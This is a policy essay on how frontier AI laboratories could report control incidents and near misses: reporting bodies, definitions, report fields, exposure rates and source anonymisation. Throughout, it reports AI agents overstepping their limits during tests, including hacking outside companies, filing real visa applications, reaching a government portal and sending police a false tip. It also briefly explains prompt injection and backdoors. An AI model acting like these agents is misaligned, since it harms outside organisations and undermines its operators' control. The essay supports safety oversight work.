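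Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. The alliance is relying on companies' existing habit of warning one another about cyberattacks. But a company that reports an attack on itself is a victim, while a laboratory that reports its agent breaking into somebody else's server may be admitting liability. The lack of pushback is also weak evidence that laboratories will share, while those with the most to admit remain outside the alliance.

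Confidentiality would not hide an incident for long. Members would have to warn the affected organisation, which could then sue. They would also have to publish a preliminary factual report when appropriate. In the reporting decision, p therefore stays high for incidents. Near misses are better suited to confidential reporting, since there may be no victim to notify. Members who report them would mainly have to worry about a court order for the records or a leak.

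### What has happened to SAFE since August

SAFE was still a draft, not a working system, in September 2026, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a current request for comments.

The alliance had more than 120 members in early August, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined. Those three were still not members in October, and neither was Meta, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). When asked whether companies would share with rivals, Nvidia's Mark Weatherford conceded that some would always ask if it was in their interest. He pointed to the number of participants and to the "hundreds and hundreds" more that the Linux Foundation was vetting.

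A reporting pool can have many members and still miss most of the relevant events. The airlines' pool had far fewer members, but they ran almost all US airline operations. SAFE could sign up a thousand companies and still learn only indirectly about agents in tests at OpenAI or Anthropic. For the same reason, Cybersecurity Dive doubted that the guidelines would gain much traction.

The alliance's purpose may also discourage some laboratories from joining. It promotes open models as the basis of secure AI, so by joining, a company that keeps its best models closed would be supporting a competitor's argument. This can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI and Google signed the open letter that led to the alliance, and both have released some open models.

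### A standards body from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that three of the absent laboratories hoped to launch their own standards body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which is similar to SAFE. OpenAI has confirmed that it is working on such a body with Google and Anthropic, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

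The plans for SAFA include rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's report. SAFA would also accredit auditors and spell out how laboratories should keep their voluntary safety promises. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself or how to divide that work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body.

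Rules for reports would help even without a new receiver, since the laboratories could at least compare events. A greater worry is that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed the idea, modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers and can fine or expel them. If SAFA had similar powers and also collected near-miss reports, it would repeat the arrangement that pilots rejected in 1975. It could avoid this by leaving the reports to a separate receiver.

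Competitors object to the body for other reasons. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). 李 reports that Meta would probably be outside the first round of assessments. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, has said he is "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from that law. A rule that let laboratories share only incident reports, and not prices or product plans, would be easier to defend than a general licence to coordinate.

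If SAFE and SAFA both go ahead, each could cover only part of an attack like July's. The laboratory whose agent attacked would follow SAFA's rules, and the victim would report to SAFE. Neither body could reconstruct the whole event unless they exchanged evidence and used the same definitions.

### The White House demand for immediate disclosure

The US government intervened in October 2026 after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department in May and August. The model had been told to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website. The department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

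The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, then told AI companies to report incidents with their models immediately and to put right any harm without delay. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says that the Force later used its first formal meeting to assign Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to work out how laboratories should report breaches, hacks and similar events to the government. Hoefer's description of the assignment does not mention near misses, but voluntary practices that three federal agencies published the day after that meeting do cover them.

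Critics of such a demand can argue that pressure makes companies less candid. Hoefer notes that a good report sets out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, information that would be just as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. A laboratory can feel threatened even if the White House announces no fine. In 2025 Michael's department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to 200 million dollars each, so a frank report could reach an important customer. American hospitals already hold back reports because they fear how the health department will use them.

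Pressure can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. If they must disclose whatever they find, the easiest way to comply is to search fewer logs. Companies that do search could have an enormous amount to report. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents had acted outside acceptable bounds. Companies can't sensibly be expected to report all of these "immediately", and officials would struggle to find the serious ones if they did.

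The case for mandatory reporting is that outsiders have waited months to learn about incidents. An OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal for health statistics in June, but the public learned of it only on 23 September, from the prime minister. Philadelphia police received a false homicide tip from an Anthropic model in July and didn't get an explanation until early October. Justin Philip Flores, who commented under Accascina's article, sees a common pattern in which the public knew nothing until the companies chose to speak. People can't correct for false information if they don't know an agent sent it to them, and a company that decides privately when to tell them has little reason to hurry.

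These delays are strong evidence against relying on goodwill when an agent has affected an outsider, but weaker evidence for the particular remedy. Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip only in late September, so most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew. A duty to disclose immediately would have saved days or perhaps a couple of weeks, while better monitoring would have saved months. Flores also claims that Anthropic did not examine its logs until OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. If he is right, one laboratory's report led another to find its failures, and a threat of punishment could make that less likely.

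A government could require prompt reports of events that reach outsiders and protect reports of near misses that do not. It could also punish a laboratory for concealing an event but not for the event itself. A legal duty does not guarantee reports, and American hospitals often failed to file required ones. But the victim of an agent's intrusion can sometimes discover it, which gives the laboratory a reason to report first. The laboratory lacks that reason when a near miss stays on its own servers, so the government depends on its willingness to report.

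### Australia and other countries

Australia may try a combination of this kind. On 10 November 2026 its government announced plans for a new regulator and for mandatory, rapid incident reporting, with significant penalties for companies that break the rules. A review of the health-portal incident, released the same day, recommended exploring protections for reports of incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government accepted the review's recommendations, but that its announcement did not address limits on how officials may use what companies report.

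Most countries have less than this. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compared 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The comparison used public information up to 31 August, so it would have missed private channels and the American and Australian moves that autumn. The results are not meant to be read as a ranking, but the report identifies incident reporting, improvement after incidents and the exchange of information across borders as particularly evident gaps. If a laboratory's agent breaks into a computer in another country, that country may have no one responsible for receiving the report.

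### The channels compared

| Channel | Who may report | Who receives | Near misses | Protection | What other laboratories get | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's public statement | The company | Everyone | If the company chooses | None | Whatever the company publishes | In use |
| OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy | Staff and others who work for OpenAI | OpenAI | Yes | Rule against retaliation for reporting | Nothing directly | Revised version published in January 2026 |
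| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Other members | No category of their own | Private agreement | Members learn of vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities | Agreement announced in March 2025 |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Anyone | MITRE | Not named | Anonymised before sharing | Anonymised data, for trusted contributors | Opened in October 2024 |
| SAFE | Participating organisations | The exchange | Certain kinds | Confidential handling, no safe harbour | Recommendations, tests and configurations | Draft |
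| SAFA | Developers of leading models | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Common rules for incident reports | Planned |
| Super Intelligence Force | AI developers | Federal officials | Not mentioned | None announced | Not settled | Demand made, process in design |

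## What to report, and in what form

A receiver can combine reports from different laboratories only if the laboratories describe the same kinds of event in the same way. The closest thing to a shared standard is a list of ten voluntary practices that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), National Security Agency (NSA) and National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published on 16 October 2026. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies wrote it for organisations that train and test highly capable agents, especially unreleased ones with reduced safeguards.

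### What makes an event a control incident

The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, so the agencies' main term is "SI control incident". The definition, which National Law Review reproduces, has four conditions:

- one or more agents took an action
- the action was significant
- the action was "uninstructed"
- it compromised a policy, control or security measure that the operator had imposed to define the task or to ensure human oversight

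An event can meet the conditions without causing harm, and the operator's limit can be implicit. An engineer who gives an agent a practice form may not think to write "do not send this to a real government office", but an agent that sends it to one has still crossed a limit.

In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, a computer system is the target, whereas in a control incident, the AI system is the source. One event can be both. The July attack on Hugging Face was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face. Other control incidents involve no hacking, such as when an agent makes an unauthorised payment or writes to strangers.

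An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. Suppose an attacker hides a command in a web page telling the agent to email a customer list to an outside address, which is called prompt injection. If the agent reads the page and obeys, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it isn't a control incident. They treat actions caused by a deliberately planted backdoor the same way. If the agent instead emails the list because that seems a quick way to finish its task, the action is uninstructed and can count as a control incident.

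Excluding attacks separates two problems that need different remedies. If attacks and unprompted misbehaviour went into one total, nobody could tell whether agents were becoming less reliable or attackers more active. The security executive who wrote in TechRadar calls the exclusion a blind spot, and his objection has merit where both problems involve the same weak control. For example, an agent that can email anyone is dangerous with or without an attacker. A laboratory may also need days to find out whether an attacker was involved. A shared form could therefore ask who instructed the action and offer four answers: the operator, an attacker, nobody, or not yet known.

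Some instructions are hard to classify even with all the facts. In AISI's hacking challenge, one agent left instructions on GitHub that later agents followed. The first agent was not the operator, and the definition doesn't settle whether it was an adversarial source. An operator's own instructions can also be vague. Before a Claude model sent its false murder tip to Philadelphia police, Anthropic had asked it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic acknowledged that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to a CBS News passage in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026). Laboratories could classify the tip as instructed because it was an example task, or as uninstructed because nobody had asked for false evidence.

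### When a risk is "reasonably foreseeable"

The agencies define a near miss by its "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming an incident. "Imminent" is fairly clear, because it suggests that the agent's next step would have crossed the limit. "Reasonably foreseeable" is much wider, and the definition does not specify who should have foreseen the risk or which safeguards that person may assume would have worked.

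Suppose two laboratories run the same test for a month. At each, agents try 400 times to reach an outside website. A network filter blocks 397 attempts, and a second filter behind it blocks the other three. Laboratory A reasons that nobody could foresee an incident while both filters were working, and reports only the three attempts that got past one of them. Laboratory B points out that, under the practices themselves, operators should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Anyone who accepts this can foresee that an attempt will eventually succeed, so B reports all 400. B's count is more than 130 times A's, which makes B look far more dangerous even though both laboratories applied the definition honestly.

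A narrower rule would require a report if one more failed safeguard would have caused an incident, or if only luck or an outsider prevented one. Under this rule, both laboratories would report three events, provided they counted safeguards in the same way. Two filters that read the same settings file can fail together, so they should count as one. A laboratory could also shorten its list by claiming safeguards that don't work, so the receiver should ask when the laboratory last tested each one.

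### The records to keep

Under the practices, operators should preserve the evidence an investigation needs. This includes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), intermediate versions saved during training, the test environment, network logs, and the actions and tool calls that a safeguard rejected. The logs should be time-stamped, tamper-resistant, and complete enough to reconstruct what the agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. People should verify the key facts, and models from outside the agent's family should cross-check them.

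The rejected actions matter most for near misses, because a blocked request may be the only trace of one. The weights and environment matter because AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, and investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident from a description alone. Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 discussed this difficulty, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

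A laboratory can keep all this material without sending it to anyone. Under the practices, it first makes any reports the law requires. It may then voluntarily send information about control incidents and near misses to NIST's AI testing centre and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The agencies want these voluntary reports to focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not just which system it compromised.

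### The OECD's criteria and Wei and Heim's dimensions

In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents, with 29 criteria covering the event, the harm, the people affected, the economic setting, the data, the model and its task. A few are mandatory, and governments can adapt the rest to their own laws. The framework is meant to work for any AI system in any industry, from a biased hiring tool to a faulty medical device, so much of it deals with the type of harm and who suffered it. Those parts would be almost empty in a near-miss report. The most useful facts would be which safeguard held and how many runs the laboratory had made, and these need their own fields.

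The OECD also runs a public monitor that labels events in the news as incidents or hazards. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) places Anthropic's breaches of three organisations between April and July 2026. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic disclosed another breach in September, which had happened in January. Because later findings can change an account, a shared report needs a version number and a way for the laboratory to correct it.

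Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* is about the reporting system and not the contents of a report. They set out seven dimensions:

1. the policy goal
2. who submits reports and who receives them
3. the type of incident
4. how far the risk has materialised, from hazard to harm
5. whether reporting is mandatory or voluntary
6. whether reporters are anonymous
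7. what happens after a report

A designer has to decide whether the goal is learning or accountability before writing the form. For learning, the form should cover what failed and what fixed it. Accountability also requires questions about who approved the run and what they knew, which make it riskier to answer honestly.

Under the October practices, laboratories voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to two government bodies. But National Law Review's summary describes no promise of anonymity and no procedure for what the agencies would do with a report. American hospitals have shown that a national database receives few reports when contributors get little in return.

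### Eight fields for a shared report

NIST is still working on the form of a report. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, recommendations from NIST's May workshop included common formats and consistent terms, and the agency plans to examine what AI reporting needs. It is also considering separate guidance for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, alongside its guidance on cybersecurity incidents involving AI.

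A shared form could start with eight fields:

1. **Event:** what the agent did, when, and which model and tools it used.
2. **Intended limit:** what the operator allowed, in the exact words of the instructions if possible.
3. **Safeguard:** which barriers failed, and which one finally held.
4. **Detection:** who or what noticed the event, and how long afterwards.
5. **Severity:** the harm that actually occurred.
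6. **Potential severity:** the harm that would have occurred if the last safeguard had failed.
7. **Exposure:** the number of runs or agent-hours in which the event could have happened.
8. **Fix:** what the laboratory changed, and whether it tested the change.

A field for potential severity prevents the problem that England's health service had, where staff recorded a near miss that could have killed someone as "no harm". It is also the easiest field to exaggerate, because a writer can imagine a way for any agent with internet access to cause a disaster. The writer should therefore assume that the last safeguard failed, change nothing else, and describe what would probably have happened next.

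An eight-field form leaves out much of what the OECD asks for, but it takes less work to complete. American patient safety organisations modified AHRQ's longer Common Formats or ignored them, which made their data harder to combine. Laboratories could add their own fields as long as they left the shared eight unchanged.

### The visa applications, field by field

Anthropic's October 2026 disclosure shows how much a public account can omit. A State Department official said there were 20 visa applications. PJ Media and HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* both date one of them to May 2026, but PJ Media dates the other 19 to August 2025 and HuffPost Greece dates them to August 2026. HuffPost Greece also describes the applications as incomplete.

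Anthropic's own post, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), names none of the organisations involved. It describes a model that abandoned a practice form for the real one. This is probably the visa case, and the table marks the entry that depends on this inference.

| Field | What the public accounts give | What they leave blank |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A model under test submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department site | Which model, in which year it filed the 19, and in how many runs |
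| Intended limit | Use of a practice form only (inferred) | The wording of the task, and whether it prohibited real sites |
| Safeguard | The department processed none of the applications | What stopped them, and which of Anthropic's controls failed |
| Detection | Anthropic found most of its cases in a review of transcripts that began in July 2026 | Whether it found this one in that review, and on what date |
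| Severity | No application processed and no system hacked | Any time that government staff spent on the applications |
| Potential severity | Nothing | What would have happened if the department had processed them |
| Exposure | Nothing | How many runs gave a model a form to fill in and access to the live web |
| Fix | No live web access in internal evaluations until monitoring proves reliable, revised tools, and automated detectors that Anthropic says it retested | How often the detectors miss a case, and whether an outsider has checked them |

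The most important gap is in the safeguard field, because the chance that a future application gets through could depend heavily on what stopped these ones. If the department ignored them only because the model had left parts blank, luck prevented the harm, and a more capable model might complete the form next time. If the department has a check that catches automated applications, someone could measure how often it fails.

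Some of the gaps have a good reason. Anthropic writes that it withheld names at the organisations' request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and that it gave less detail for the same reason. A confidential report could have included those details, and the recipient could have removed them before sharing the lesson.

A laboratory may not be able to complete a report alone, as the number 20 shows, since it came from the State Department. The department knows what arrived and why it went no further, while Anthropic knows what the model had been trying to do. But the October practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents, and the TechRadar author objects that none of the outside parties affected this year was doing either when an agent reached it. A shared form should let the affected organisation add what it knows under the same case number.

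### Exposure

Unless a report also gives the number of runs, a count of near misses mostly reflects how much a laboratory tests. Models that confused practice with reality twenty times in 100 runs would be doing so routinely, while twenty times in ten million runs would be much rarer, though still worth fixing.

Anthropic published the number of evaluation runs it reviewed for its earlier breaches. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes its July figures of 141,006 runs reviewed and three incidents across six of them, or about one run in 23,500. The rate in AISI's challenge was about one run in 12, nearly 2,000 times as high. The two rates cannot be meaningfully compared because AISI counted any unsanctioned action on the live internet, whereas Anthropic counted only unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

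The choice of denominator can change a rate just as much. Anthropic later searched far more material, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Dividing its four known incidents by 481 million gives one in 120 million, compared with one in 47,000 for the three incidents in July. This roughly 2,500-fold drop reflects the larger denominator, not a matching improvement in safety. The 481 million figure overstates the exposure unless an agent could have reached an outside system in every transcript. For the visa case, a laboratory should count only the runs in which a model had a form to fill in and could reach the live web.

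It should also include the number of those runs that someone examined. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's first review missed a batch of affected transcripts, so the fourth incident went unnoticed until September.

The form should ask for total hours as well as the number of runs, because runs differ in length. Suppose laboratory A has two near misses in 10,000 runs of six minutes each, and laboratory B has two in 500 runs of ten hours each. B's rate per run is 20 times A's. But A's agents worked for 1,000 hours and B's for 5,000, so A's rate per hour is five times B's. Runs are the better unit if the danger comes from a faulty setup at the start, and hours are better if an agent keeps looking for a way out.

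Laboratories also need a rule for counting repeats. Four of the six runs in Anthropic's July figures affected the same organisation, and the company counted them as one incident. If the 19 visa applications came from one faulty task that a model repeated, fixing that task would prevent all of them. A report should give both numbers, one incident and 19 submissions.

### Where to set the threshold

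A low threshold would produce more reports than analysts could read. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for closer review. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them by hand would take 2.3 million hours, or the work of almost 1,400 people for a year. Anthropic used its own models for much of this work. A shared receiver could also use software, but it would be reading accounts from several laboratories without the tools that each has built for its own logs.

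A less obvious drawback of a high threshold is that it can exclude instructive incidents, as Anthropic's review shows. In a passage that PJ Media reproduces, the company says it first looked for more cases as severe as the summer's breaches and found none. It then searched for less severe cases and found models submitting real forms and getting round access restrictions. If only incidents as severe as the summer's breaches had been reportable, the extended review would have produced no reports, and nobody outside the company would have learned that a model could mistake a government website for a practice page.

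SAFE's draft sets its reporting threshold mostly by type of event, such as unauthorised access to someone else's system. A list of event types is easy to apply, but an agent can do something new that isn't on it. A threshold based on actual harm would exclude nearly all near misses, while one based on potential severity would include the important ones but require more judgement.

Laboratories could avoid choosing a single threshold by reporting at two levels of detail. They would complete all eight fields for any event that was one safeguard away from an incident, could have had severe consequences, or was of a new kind. For everything else, they would send a monthly count by type, with the exposure. If four laboratories each counted a few hundred blocked attempts to get out through the same download server, the receiver would see the pattern without reading hundreds of accounts.

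The weak point is that the laboratory sorts its own events. Suppose it has 5,000 blocked attempts in a month, writes full reports on five and only counts the other 4,995. An auditor reads a random 100 of the 4,995 and finds none that deserved a full report. By the rule of three, up to 3% of the 4,995 could still be misfiled, or about 150 events. This sample would catch a laboratory that routinely played down its near misses, but would probably miss a single serious one. Auditors would do better to pick most of their sample from the kinds of event with the highest potential severity.

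## Keeping the source unidentifiable when there are few laboratories

The details that make a near-miss report useful to other laboratories also make its source hard to hide. An engineer elsewhere needs to know which tools the agent had, how the operator worded the task and which safeguard held, and each of these is a clue to whose test it was. NASA removes such clues from pilots' reports by hand, and a pilot is then hard to pick out among hundreds of thousands of others. A company that trains the most advanced models is harder to hide because it has only a handful of peers. Below, "the reporter" means the company, except where the text discusses employees.

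### Nineteen bits for a pilot, fewer than three for a laboratory

A clue that rules out half of the candidates gives one bit of information, and one that rules out three quarters gives two. Identifying one of N equally likely candidates takes log₂ N bits.

If there are roughly 500,000 licensed pilots, identifying one takes about 19 bits of information, or 19 independent details that each halve the number of candidates. A published report with three such details still leaves 62,500 pilots. For laboratories, a reasonable starting list is the six member companies of the Frontier Model Forum. Identifying one of six takes about 2.6 bits (log₂ 6), so three such details are enough.

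A flight number and a date can also identify the two pilots in a cockpit, but NASA can delete both and still have a report worth publishing. With only six laboratories, an outsider has a one-in-six chance of guessing the source even after every clue is removed. The chance is often higher because some laboratories run more tests than others. If one laboratory runs half of all agent tests, an outsider who names it will be right half the time.

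A journalist can also phone all six laboratories and ask whether the report was theirs. Each truthful denial removes a candidate, and five denials identify the sixth laboratory even if it declines to comment. To prevent this, the laboratories would have to agree in advance never to confirm or deny that a report was theirs.

### How three ordinary details identify one company

Suppose there are six AI laboratories, and an anonymised report from one of them describes an agent that reached the internet in May, during a week-long hacking test run by an outside contractor. Readers could use public information to narrow down which laboratory it was. Release dates suggest which laboratories had a new model in testing that month, published safety documents show which ones run week-long hacking tests, and the contractor's website lists its clients.

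| Detail in the report | Laboratories it fits | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| The event happened in May | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| It was a week-long hacking test | A, B, E | A, B |
| The named contractor ran it | B, C, F | B |

No single detail identifies B, but B is the only laboratory that both runs such tests and uses that contractor. Blurring the date, probably the first step someone removing identities would take, would not hide B. The receiver therefore has to check combinations of details as well as single ones.

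Naming a contractor in a report can narrow the possible sources to a few laboratories. In May 2026, Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a hacking test because Irregular, an Israeli testing firm, had set it up incorrectly. Irregular also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, so a report that named the firm would have pointed to those four laboratories.

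The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* recounts that Google said nothing publicly about the break-ins until The Wall Street Journal asked about them in September. By then the other three had disclosed similar breaches. Anyone who read a report of a May break-in that didn't name the laboratory and matched none of those disclosures would have suspected Google. They might also have suspected OpenAI, whose agents had hacked RubyGems, a public service for sharing software, in the same month. A wrong guess harms a company that was not involved, and that company may have to open its own records to clear itself.

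### Clues that pilots do not leave

Language models have recognisable writing styles, so a transcript can identify the company that made the model. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) gave the same open-ended prompts to one model from each of eight families and trained a simple classifier to guess which model had written each answer. The classifier was right 81% of the time on the original answers, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The researchers then had another model fully paraphrase every answer, and they cut words from the beginning and end and removed formatting, capital letters and punctuation. The classifier was still right 56% of the time.

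Quoting several passages makes the guess more reliable. If a classifier is right 56% of the time, spreads its errors evenly over the other seven families, and assigns two independent passages to the same family, that family is about 92% likely to be the right one. Passages from a single transcript are not fully independent, so the real figure would be lower.

The company is also easier to recognise than the model version. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) identified the model family in 80.4% of cases but the individual model in only 49.6%. A classifier in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reached 97.1% accuracy when choosing among just five well-known chatbots. An unreleased model probably shares some of its family's habits, so its outputs may still reveal which company made it.

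These experiments used ordinary written answers from a known list of models. An agent's log consists largely of short commands, and Modarres and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply on highly constrained writing tasks. A list of commands may therefore reveal less than the plans an agent writes in prose. Still, paraphrasing is a poor way to disguise a transcript, so a receiver would do better to leave the transcript out and have an analyst describe what the agent did.

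Tool names can be even more revealing. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts in *Beyond Predictable Paths* to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. A full description of an agent can include its tools and their versions, its memory, the data and services it can reach, and the outside software it depends on. If only one laboratory has a tool with a particular name, that name supplies all 2.6 bits needed to identify the laboratory. The receiver can write "a tool that installs software packages" instead, but other laboratories then can't check whether they run the same faulty version.

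A report that is anonymous when it is published can also become identifiable later. Someone could match it against any of the roughly 30 public accounts mentioned in TechRadar. The receiver has to allow for future announcements before publishing, because it can't recall a report once others have copied it.

### Publishing less, or publishing later

The simplest protection is for a trusted receiver to keep the report and publish only the lesson, such as "check that your download server cannot pass other traffic". This removes nearly all the clues to which laboratory sent the report, but readers can't check that the lesson follows from the evidence or look for lessons the receiver missed.

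*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a dedicated sharing organisation for AI, with rules for handling near-miss reports and possibly different levels of access for different members. The reports would be more useful to engineers if laboratories received more detail than the public. But other laboratories are also the readers most likely to recognise the source, because they know their rivals' contractors, test methods and former staff. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes another option, which is to keep reports confidential to the government to protect proprietary information. This would hide the details from competitors but not from officials who may have power over the company.

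Broader categories let a receiver publish more than a bare lesson. The receiver could require every published combination of details to fit at least three laboratories, which is a form of k-anonymity. In the example above, the month, the type of test and the contractor each fit at least three laboratories, but every pair fits only one or two. The receiver could therefore publish any one of these details, and should choose the one readers most need, such as the contractor's name if the contractor's setup was at fault. The receiver can apply this rule only as well as it knows what each laboratory does, and a rival that knows more might still identify the source.

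Delaying a report makes the date less revealing, but the other laboratories stay exposed in the meantime. Suppose each of the other five has a 2% chance per week of the same failure. Withholding the report for 26 weeks would allow an average of 5 × 26 × 0.02 = 2.6 repeats. Delay also doesn't hide the contractor or the tools, and it gives the laboratories time to make announcements that help outsiders identify the source.

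A receiver could instead wait until three of the six laboratories have reported the same failure and then publish one account for all of them. This would make suspicion less damaging, because a failure at half the leading companies looks like an industry problem. It would not make any one laboratory less likely to be suspected, since outsiders would know that each had a 50% chance of being among the three.

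Batching delays reports of rare failures the longest. If each of six laboratories has a particular failure about once a year, at random, then after the first report it takes an average of 1/5 of a year for a second laboratory to have it and another 1/4 of a year for a third, a total of a little over five months. If each has it once in ten years, the average wait is four and a half years. Laboratories are also least likely to learn about rare failures from their own tests, so a receiver that batches reports would still need to immediately send out the lesson alone when a failure could be serious.

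### Adding up counts that nobody reveals

Laboratories can also use secret sharing to learn how common a failure is without telling anyone their own numbers. Suppose laboratories A, B and C had 4, 0 and 7 near misses of one type. Each picks two numbers between 0 and 99 at random, then chooses a third in the same range so that the last two digits of the sum equal its count. It keeps one number and sends one to each of the other two laboratories.

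| Laboratory | True count | Number for A | Number for B | Number for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 61 | 18 | 25 |
| B | 0 | 37 | 92 | 71 |
| C | 7 | 45 | 83 | 79 |
| Last two digits of column total | – | 43 | 93 | 75 |

A's three numbers add up to 104, which ends in 04. B's add up to 200 and C's to 207. Each laboratory then announces only the last two digits of its column total. Those add up to 43 + 93 + 75 = 211, and the last two digits give the correct total of 11. The 45 that C sent to A reveals nothing on its own, because a random number between 0 and 99 could belong to any count. (For totals of 100 or more, the laboratories would need a larger range.)

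The total still reveals some information. A contributed 4, so it knows that B and C had 7 between them. If A and B share their counts, they can work out C's. With six laboratories, five would have to share their counts to work out the sixth's. Nobody can check that a laboratory entered its true count, and the total doesn't show what went wrong or how to fix it.

However, secret sharing could make batching safer. Each quarter the receiver could send out a standard list of failures, and each laboratory would enter 1 for every failure it had experienced and 0 for the rest. The laboratories concerned would write full reports only when the total for a failure reached three. The list would have to be long and include failures that nobody had reported, because a laboratory that proposed a new item would be hinting at its own experience.

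### Why random noise does not solve the problem

Statistical agencies often protect people by adding random noise to published figures. Differential privacy formalises this idea by ensuring that one contributor's data can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger protection. The usual method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, with a typical size of Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one contributor can change the figure.

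With ε = 0.5, the factor is about 1.65, so an outsider who thought it 50% likely that a laboratory had a failure could become at most 62% sure. If the figure is the number of laboratories that had the failure, Δ is 1 and the typical noise is 2. About 95% of the time, the noise lies between −6 and +6, so a true answer of 3 would come out between −3 and 9. That range is wider than the range of possible answers, 0 to 6.

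Noise of the same size could hide a single report among the 200,000 that the American patient safety database received in a year, and it would barely change the total. But the laboratories want to hide a whole company's contribution, which might be a sixth of the data or more. If one laboratory could have up to 20 near misses, Δ rises to 20 and the typical noise to 40, which is far larger than a total of 11. Choosing ε = 3 makes the number of affected laboratories fairly accurate again, but the factor becomes 20, and an outsider could go from 50% to 95% sure.

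*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which argues that insurers should lead the pooling of AI incident data, calls anonymising and aggregating the data "an eminently solvable engineering problem". This is plausible for companies that only use AI, because identifying one company among 5,000 takes about 12 bits of information, and insurers setting prices need to know how often losses occur more than they need the details of each one. It is much less plausible for six laboratories that want to learn from the details of one another's incidents.

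### Confidential or anonymous reports

Confidential reports let the receiver ask follow-up questions and, as at NASA, match accounts of the same event. Matching matters for AI because one event can easily produce several reports. After Gemini's break-ins, Google, Irregular and the three hacked companies could each have filed a report, and a receiver that didn't know who had sent the reports might have counted five separate events.

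Anonymous reports would also undermine batching, because three reports of the same failure could come from three laboratories, from one laboratory reporting three times, or from a rival that invented them.

The advantage of anonymity is that the receiver has no name to reveal, even if a court subpoenas its files or someone steals them. The experts that Pustozerova and colleagues consulted raised data leaks and attacks on the reporting system as risks. A collection of the leading laboratories' unpatched weaknesses would be an attractive target.

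Leaving off the name protects a laboratory only if the report is vague. A report with all eight fields filled in and a transcript attached could identify one of six companies almost as well as its name would. To keep the laboratory anonymous after a leak, the report would have to omit most of what makes it useful. Confidential reporting therefore seems the better choice for companies, provided the receiver limits what it keeps.

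A receiver for AI reports could adapt NASA's practice of returning the identity strip. It could keep the company's name and logs for 30 days while it asked questions, checked for duplicates and wrote the lesson, then delete both unless it had a legal duty to preserve them. If it received ten reports a month, a break-in would expose the names and logs for about ten reports instead of the past year's 120. The company could keep a random case number and use it to send a correction later. A case number also allows some follow-up on a report that was anonymous from the start, if the sender returns to read the receiver's questions. The receiver could not use it to determine whether two reports came from the same sender.

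### Hiding an employee from her own company

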